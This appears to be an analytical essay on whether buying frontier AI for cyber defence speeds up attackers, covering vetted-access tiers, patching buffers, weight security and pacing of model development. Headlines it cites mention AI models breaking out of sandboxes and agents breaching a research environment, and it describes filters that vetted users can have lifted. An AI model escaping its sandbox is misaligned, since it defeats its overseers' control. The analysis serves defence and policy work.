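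It also matters who does the searching and repairing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes companies invest in defence, and that attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't. A hospital with old software can remain at a disadvantage against attackers even as Google gains an advantage over them.

Spending a little more on defence may attract attackers. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker's most profitable level of effort rises as the defender starts to spend more, because the attacker has to work harder for the same prize. The attacker's effort falls only after the defender's spending passes a certain point, and eventually the attacker gives up. In this model, as in the table, an intermediate level of defence is the worst.

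*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less favourable to defenders. It defines a ratio R, the extra insecurity from one more unit of AI for the attacker divided by the security gained from one more unit for the defender. When R is below 1, the defender has the marginal advantage. Before either side has invested, R depends only on how effective each side's first unit is. Once both have invested, AI also helps the attacker erode existing defences, which adds a term to R that grows with the amount of defence. The attacker's marginal advantage can therefore rise as defenders invest more, the opposite of what happens in the right half of the curve that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

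If each unit of AI bought for defence gives attackers k units, the purchase improves security as long as k times the ratio R is below 1. When R is 0.5, defenders gain as long as each unit they buy gives attackers fewer than two. When R is 1.5, that limit falls to two-thirds of a unit.

The two models give different results because in one, security is a finite list of flaws, and in the other, it is an endless contest. Securing a browser with a fixed amount of old code is closer to the first, while detecting intruders or fraudulent messages is closer to the second, since attackers can always try another disguise.

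### What happened after Project Glasswing

Repaired flaws stay repaired, and a repair in widely used software protects everyone who installs it, whereas an air conditioner protects only its owner and leaves the neighbours slightly hotter. If repairs remove more of the hazard than the extra AI adds, g is negative. With the estimate of 0.03, repairs would have to remove only about 3 per cent of the hazard to offset what the AI adds.

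Mosk looked for such an effect in public records of exploited flaws. The Glasswing firms' flaws became about two-thirds less likely to be exploited within a month of disclosure, relative to Chinese firms' flaws. But the number exploited did not change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed Glasswing flaws within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share fell because the firms were disclosing many more flaws, and attackers were apparently not using the additional ones.

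That result counts against a strong loop. Public code for exploiting the firms' flaws became about two-thirds more common, but attackers did not turn the extra disclosures into extra attacks. The result also gives no evidence of a negative loop. Before the launch, attackers already had most of the flaws they would use between April and September, so any benefit would come later. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and an effect of 3 per cent would be too small to detect.

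Independent researchers may have spread the benefit to other companies. Those who had previously searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other companies outside China. Mosk suggests that these researchers moved to code the AI had not reached, although part of the shift may continue an earlier trend.

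A more worrying case came in October 2026, when security companies used AI to help find critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. After the disclosure on 21 October, the web security firm Cloudflare saw hacking attempts rise into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It is unclear whether the attackers used AI. The two cases are compatible, because Mosk counted the flaws attackers used and Cloudflare counted attempts. PHP also runs on a great many separately managed servers, so fixes probably reach them more slowly than they reach a browser that updates itself.

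Some defences reduce the response by making a better model unnecessary. The same article describes a test by the security firm Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys, such as files of fake passwords, 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers. Decoys cost almost nothing and need no AI, though attackers may learn to recognise them.

### A worked example with a four-month head start

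In a simple example of the balance between speed and repair, vetted defenders get a new model 120 days before attackers get an equal one. Old software contains flaws that only this generation of models can find. Each flaw still unrepaired when attackers get their model does the same harm every day until the software goes out of use. That date is fixed at 365 days after attackers would have got their model without any defensive demand. For simplicity, nobody repairs anything after attackers get their model.

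If defensive demand brings the attackers forward by d days and defenders repair a share p of the flaws first, harm changes from 365 to (1 − p) × (365 + d). The two are equal when

d = 365 × p / (1 − p)

The share p depends on how quickly defenders find flaws, fix them and get users to install the updates.

| Time to repair half the remaining flaws | Repaired in 120 days | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|
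| 60 days | 75% | 1,095 days |
| 120 days | 50% | 365 days |
| 1 year | 20% | 93 days |
| 3 years | 7% | 29 days |

The earlier estimate of d was 9 days, or 14 with rivalry between states. Defence passes the test easily, even if repairs are very slow.

That calculation, however, treats the whole head start as a result of defensive demand. If ordinary sales would have paid for the model and the developer would have let defenders use it first anyway, defenders repair the same share of flaws with or without the extra demand. The demand then only gets the model built sooner, so attackers arrive 9 days earlier and harm rises by about 2.5 per cent.

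Building the new model sooner can still help if attackers get their models from an independent rival whose timetable doesn't change. Getting it 9 days earlier then lengthens the defenders' head start from 120 to 129 days. If defenders repair half the remaining flaws every 120 days, harm falls by about 5 per cent.

The truth probably lies between these cases. At that speed of repair, acceleration reduces harm only if it moves the attackers' date by less than about two-thirds as much as the defenders'. If repairs take a year to halve the stock, the limit is about two-fifths. Open-weight models have stayed several months behind closed ones, with no clear trend in the gap, even as frontier models improved quickly. This suggests that the two dates move almost together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that open-weight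 models with cyber skills were only a few months behind the frontier. On this evidence, giving defenders early access looks well justified, but speeding up the frontier for their sake does not.

### Where capabilities differ from emissions

Air conditioning works just as well if wind turbines replace the coal station, because carbon dioxide is only a by-product. Defenders who need a frontier model need the capability itself, which is also what can spread, so no cleaner version would do the same work. This makes the AI loop harder to break and pushes towards a larger gain. However, developers earn money from capability and so have a reason to keep it to themselves, while a power station has no such reason to contain its carbon dioxide. A closed model with few users spreads more slowly than a gas would.

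Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so how much a defence adds to the hazard depends on who prompts developers to create a capability and hardly at all on how many people then use it. This makes the feedback weaker for ordinary users and stronger for the few large buyers whose demand decides what developers build. Cheap copying also makes mistakes harder to reverse, because nobody can recall a published model the way a country can close a coal station.

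The warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, but the danger from an AI capability can fade as people repair the flaws it can find. A model that could break into most browsers in 2026 may be nearly useless against those of 2030. This tends to make the feedback loop for software weaker than a comparison with climate would suggest.

This is less true in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Pilz and colleagues also raise doubts about defence in that field. Even a modest gain for offence in biology could matter more than a large one in software.

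Thresholds make this calculation less reliable. Warming adds harm fairly smoothly, so a thousandth of a degree does roughly a thousandth of the damage of a degree. An AI capability can be harmless until it suddenly works, as when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra completed every run. Bringing such a jump forward by 9 days adds 9 days of exposure unless defenders are already prepared. Where one successful attack could be catastrophic and the repairs will arrive on a fixed date, those 9 days could do far more harm than a gain of 0.03 implies. Averages over many ordinary attacks cannot show how likely such harm is.

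## Keeping AI defences while slowing the spread to attackers

Developers and governments can weaken the loop even without a cleaner substitute for frontier models. They can give defenders a model first, help them use the time before attackers catch up, favour tools that are less useful for attack, guard the model itself, or delay the next one.

### Letting defenders in first

A developer can extend defenders' head start by giving its most capable model to defenders it has vetted and selling everyone else a version that refuses dangerous tasks.

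OpenAI uses a filter outside the model to screen requests about hacking, and also trains the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filter from general models, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, which refuse much less. OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The Blue tier adds almost nothing for this kind of work, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with the filter and 2 per cent without it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95 per cent.

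GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused every task in one test of remote attacks, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the top level of its risk scale, and limits it to selected Red customers.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to any customer, but its filters block tasks such as writing attacks and pass the request to an older model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser filters for vetted users. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divided those users into three tiers.

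| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing attacks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight controls and bank transfers |

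Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants for the lowest tier must prove their identity and describe their work, but organisations only have to attest that their logins and access keys are secure. Red teams must also supply evidence, such as professional certificates or a past test report.

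Some of the organisations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been repaired. Without the number repaired, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the software became.

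### Who is left out, and what leaks

The first companies given access were large, and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50, choosing those whose software many people rely on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the total is 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing were about one in a thousand of those in need.

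When access is limited, it makes sense to give it to the organisations that write and repair widely used software, since most others only install it. But nobody will look for flaws in the programs that a town council commissioned from a local contractor unless the contractor or the council gets access.

Access has widened since then. invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that signageOS, whose software manages about 180,000 advertising and information screens, now uses Mythos to check its code. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did once Glasswing's free credits ran out. Anthropic has also put its Mythos models into Claude Security, a code-scanning product that business customers can use without joining the programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how security companies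 can build its cyber models into the products and services they sell, so a council might benefit through a supplier. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

Defenders outside the United States may wait longer. Singh reports in *CERT-In Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that India's national cyber response team had access to Mythos Preview by November 2026 and was running small, controlled experiments with it. By then the first partners had used the model for at least seven months, and GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched it at attacking Chrome's engine, had been out since August. Access can also stop suddenly. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

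Some security researchers say the restrictions on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They are right about any skill that open-weight models already have, because withholding it from defenders no longer keeps it from attackers. It therefore makes sense to relax a restriction once an open-weight model has the skill it covers, and to keep restrictions on skills that only closed models have. Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction, since Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1.

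Wider access also brings more leaks. Suppose each approved person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of misusing an account or having it stolen. If 200 organisations each have 25 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39 per cent. With 200,000 users, a leak is practically certain. But the developer can watch what a thief does with a stolen account, and the thief loses access when the developer closes it. This is much less serious than the theft of the model itself, so a programme can tolerate some leaks if the developer notices them quickly.

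### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) against trying to prevent any spread of dangerous capabilities. The cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, so the controls would have to cover more and more people and become increasingly intrusive. She suggests preparing during the *adaptation buffer*, the interval between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability.

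In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Open models have a measured lag of 4 to 10 months in cyber skills, which gives a similar buffer.

Organisations install fixes slowly by comparison. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once fixes were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government had listed as already exploited. About 8 per cent were still open after a year. The 2025 edition found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 per cent of the listed flaws in devices on the edge of their networks, such as those that let staff log in from home, during the year. The median time to fix them was 32 days. These figures cover flaws known to be under attack, so ordinary fixes probably take longer. They also predate Mythos, and some organisations may have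 sped up since.

Only part of a buffer of several months is available for installing fixes, because defenders must first find a flaw, check it and publish a repair. The table assumes those steps take 90 days. It shows the share of machines still exposed when attackers get an equal model, if half of the remaining machines install the fix every 55 days or every 14 days.

| Buffer | Days left to install | Exposed, half fixed every 55 days | Exposed, half fixed every 14 days |
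|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 30 | 69% | 23% |
| 6 months | 90 | 32% | 1% |
| 10 months | 210 | 7% | almost none |

With a four-month buffer, installing fixes four times as fast protects slightly more machines than extending the buffer by two months. The low estimates of how many machines remain unprotected are too hopeful, because some machines never get the fix. If half the remaining flaws were fixed every 55 days, only 1 per cent would still be open after a year, but Verizon found that 8 per cent were.

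The work before installation is also under strain. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws. If an engineer needs a day to repair and test each of the 129,000 flaws, the work would occupy about 560 engineers for a year. In OpenAI's research on the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 flaws. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs and was still working on others. However, The Vanguard USA relays a claim that developers had already patched everything.

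One worry about Toner's plan is that people don't prepare just because they have time. Organisations have already had years to follow the NCSC's advice. The plan works best where few people have to act. A browser maker that updates its users' machines overnight can use a four-month buffer well, but a hospital that has to test its scanners after every update may not. The hospital would do better to use the buffer for lasting changes, such as taking the scanners off the internet. Software makers could also make a lasting change by using frontier models now to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, as Anthropic suggests.

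### Putting the safer technology first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed changing the order in which technologies arrive, which he called *differential technological development*. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but possible to influence when it arrived. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For biology, this meant speeding up vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

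In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for research funders and governments. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it does, and substitutes give the same benefit with less risk. Training a model to refuse attack requests is a safety technology, and an air filter is a defensive one. A small program that finds software flaws but cannot exploit them would be a substitute for a frontier model.

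Funders can act on this advice without anyone's permission. Speeding up defenders by a month widens the gap as much as delaying attackers by a month, but it only requires money, while delaying attackers requires control over every developer. The money is most effective when spent on defences that need no AI, because these give attackers nothing to copy.

Narrow tools are harder to judge, because a tool built for security is not necessarily safer than a general one. GPT-6 Cyber is more specialised than Astra but also more dangerous, scoring 40 per cent at finding weaknesses in websites against Astra's 32 per cent.

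A developer can instead limit the output that customers see. Anthropic lets approved companies offer "constrained products", whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A customer might receive a list of repairs but not the attack that showed they were needed. An attacker who bought such a product would learn about flaws only in code he submitted, but he could submit an open-source program that hospitals use. The product therefore still needs checks on who owns the code, which are easier to do for a company's private software.

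A constrained product built on a frontier model blocks misuse but doesn't reduce demand for frontier models. Only using a weaker model would reduce that demand, and defenders would lose some protection. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. The older flaws may have been in both models' training data, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. One security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. A weaker model is probably good enough for a council's website, but probably not for a browser.

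### Guarding the weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, defenders lose their head start that day. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so stealing the weights of either would give the thief the skills that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

In the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the best-equipped states when those states make the theft a top priority. They recommended keeping copies in few places, giving few people access, guarding against insiders and using chips that keep the weights encrypted except during calculation. They judged that the highest level would take years to reach and need government help.

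Costly security against theft can be worthwhile even if open models catch up within months, because those months are the only time defenders have an advantage. Strong states are also the most likely to steal a model, and they would know how to use an unrestricted one at once. Once an open model matches the protected one, however, the extra security protects only the developer's business.

Guarding the weights conflicts with defenders' wish to run models themselves, so developers have begun to offer compromises. Approved American public-sector teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, including work under arms-export rules. Another Anthropic system, still in private testing, checks for misuse while prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. A hospital could then use the model without the developer storing its patient records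 or giving it a copy of the model.

### Pacing the frontier

The most direct way to reduce the driver is to build the next model later. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, took up the idea in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, then the industry to coordinate on speed, then governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could check whether companies keep to an agreed pace.

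Opponents reply that slowing down also delays defenders. That depends on who slows down and when. Suppose a leading developer gets a new capability in month 0 and gives it to defenders, and a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same capability in month 6.

| What happens | Defenders get it | Attackers get it | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows | Month 0 | Month 6 | 6 months |
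| Leader waits two months, rival does not | Month 2 | Month 6 | 4 months |
| Leader waits two months and the rival, which imitates it, is delayed equally | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Everyone works at half speed after month 0 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |

Opponents are right about a pause by a single company with independent rivals. A slowdown helps defenders most when everyone joins it after defenders have the current model, because it delays the attackers' copy without taking anything from the defenders. That kind of slowdown is also the hardest to arrange, since a developer in a country that stays out gains on everyone else.

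Most defenders would currently lose little if the next model were delayed, because they already have more suspected flaws than they can check and repair. Mozilla might lose more. One of its engineers says each generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. For a company that repairs flaws quickly, a six-month wait for the next model means six more months with flaws that an uncooperative rival might find.

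Without pacing, the buffer may shrink. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps up to 3. If AI sped up a rival's research by a factor of 1.9, the rival could do six months of catching up in a little over three. This is a rough guide, because a faster research team still has to wait for chips and training runs.

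Anthropic has tried a limited form of restraint. While training Mythos 5.2, it held back gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models, and it says ordinary programming did not suffer. But METR tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the one on sale, so Anthropic already had the more capable model. Withholding the skill from customers protects the head start by making the skill harder for rivals to use or imitate, but does not by itself slow Anthropic's work on the next model.
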